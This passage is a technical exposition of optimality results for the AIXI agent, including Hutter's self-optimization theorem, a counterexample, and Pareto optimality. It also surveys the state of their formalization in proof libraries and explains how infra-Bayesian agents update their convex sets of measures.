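AIXI maximizes expected reward over a mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$ of environments. Marcus Hutter's self-optimization theorem gives a condition under which an agent of this kind does almost as well as one that knows the true environment. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the expected average reward of policy $\pi$ over $m$ steps in $\nu$, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $V_\nu^*$ be the best possible value. If $\pi_\xi$ maximizes the value in the mixture, then for every policy $\pi$ and every environment $\mu$ in the class

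$$w_\mu\bigl(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\bigr)\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi}\bigr).$$

To prove it, we add to the left side the corresponding nonnegative terms for all other environments. The value in the mixture is the weighted sum of the values in the environments, so replacing $\pi_\xi$ by $\pi$ cannot decrease the total shortfall. If some choice of $\pi$ for each $m$ makes the shortfall tend to 0 in every environment, the right side tends to 0, and so does the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$.

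In the earlier example with two levers, the policy that tries the right lever once has a weighted shortfall of $0.375/m$. The environment in which the right lever gives reward has weight 1/4, so the Bayesian agent falls short there by at most $1.5/m$, or 0.015 over 100 steps.

But the theorem does not apply to AIXI's full class. In one computable environment, going left on the first step gives reward 1 forever and going right gives 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. A policy that goes left with probability $q$ falls short by $1-q$ in the first and by $q$ in the second, so no policy does well in both. A formal theorem about AIXI with this hypothesis would therefore be vacuously true. Pareto optimality does apply to AIXI, because a policy that did at least as well as $\pi_\xi$ in every environment, and better in one, would also have a higher value in the mixture, and $\pi_\xi$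 already maximizes that value.

| Ingredient | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Distribution over histories, for true probabilities | in a central library |
| Exchange of limits and infinite sums | in a central library |
| Prefix complexity and semimeasures for prediction | in a stand-alone package |
| Mixture of all environments that a program can approximate from below | not found |
| Closed convex sets of measures with added constants | ungraded |

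A user could now formalize both optimality arguments for a countable class of ordinary environments and a fixed horizon. The obstacle for AIXI is the mixture over its own class of environments. Catt and Norrish formalized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4, partly motivated by AIXI, but stopped well short of formalizing this mixture.

Infra-Bayesian agents, which Kosoy's group uses to study several agents at once, replace each probability distribution with a convex set of measures and maximize the worst-case expected reward. The last row of the table comes from the way they learn. Suppose the agent sees red or blue with probability 1/2 each. After red it can choose a gamble or a sure reward of 0.4, and it considers two hypotheses:

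- Under the first, the gamble pays 1 and blue pays 0.
- Under the second, the gamble pays 0 and blue pays 1.

Before the observation, planning to gamble guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while planning to take the sure reward guarantees only 0.2. If the agent ignores the blue branch after seeing red, the gamble's worst case is 0, so the agent abandons its plan. To prevent this, the theory pairs each measure with a constant for the reward expected in the branch that did not occur. An optimality theorem over long histories therefore needs a space of sets of these pairs, a topology on that space, and proofs that updating and taking the worst case behave well. Mathlib's weak convergence of probability measures is a starting point.
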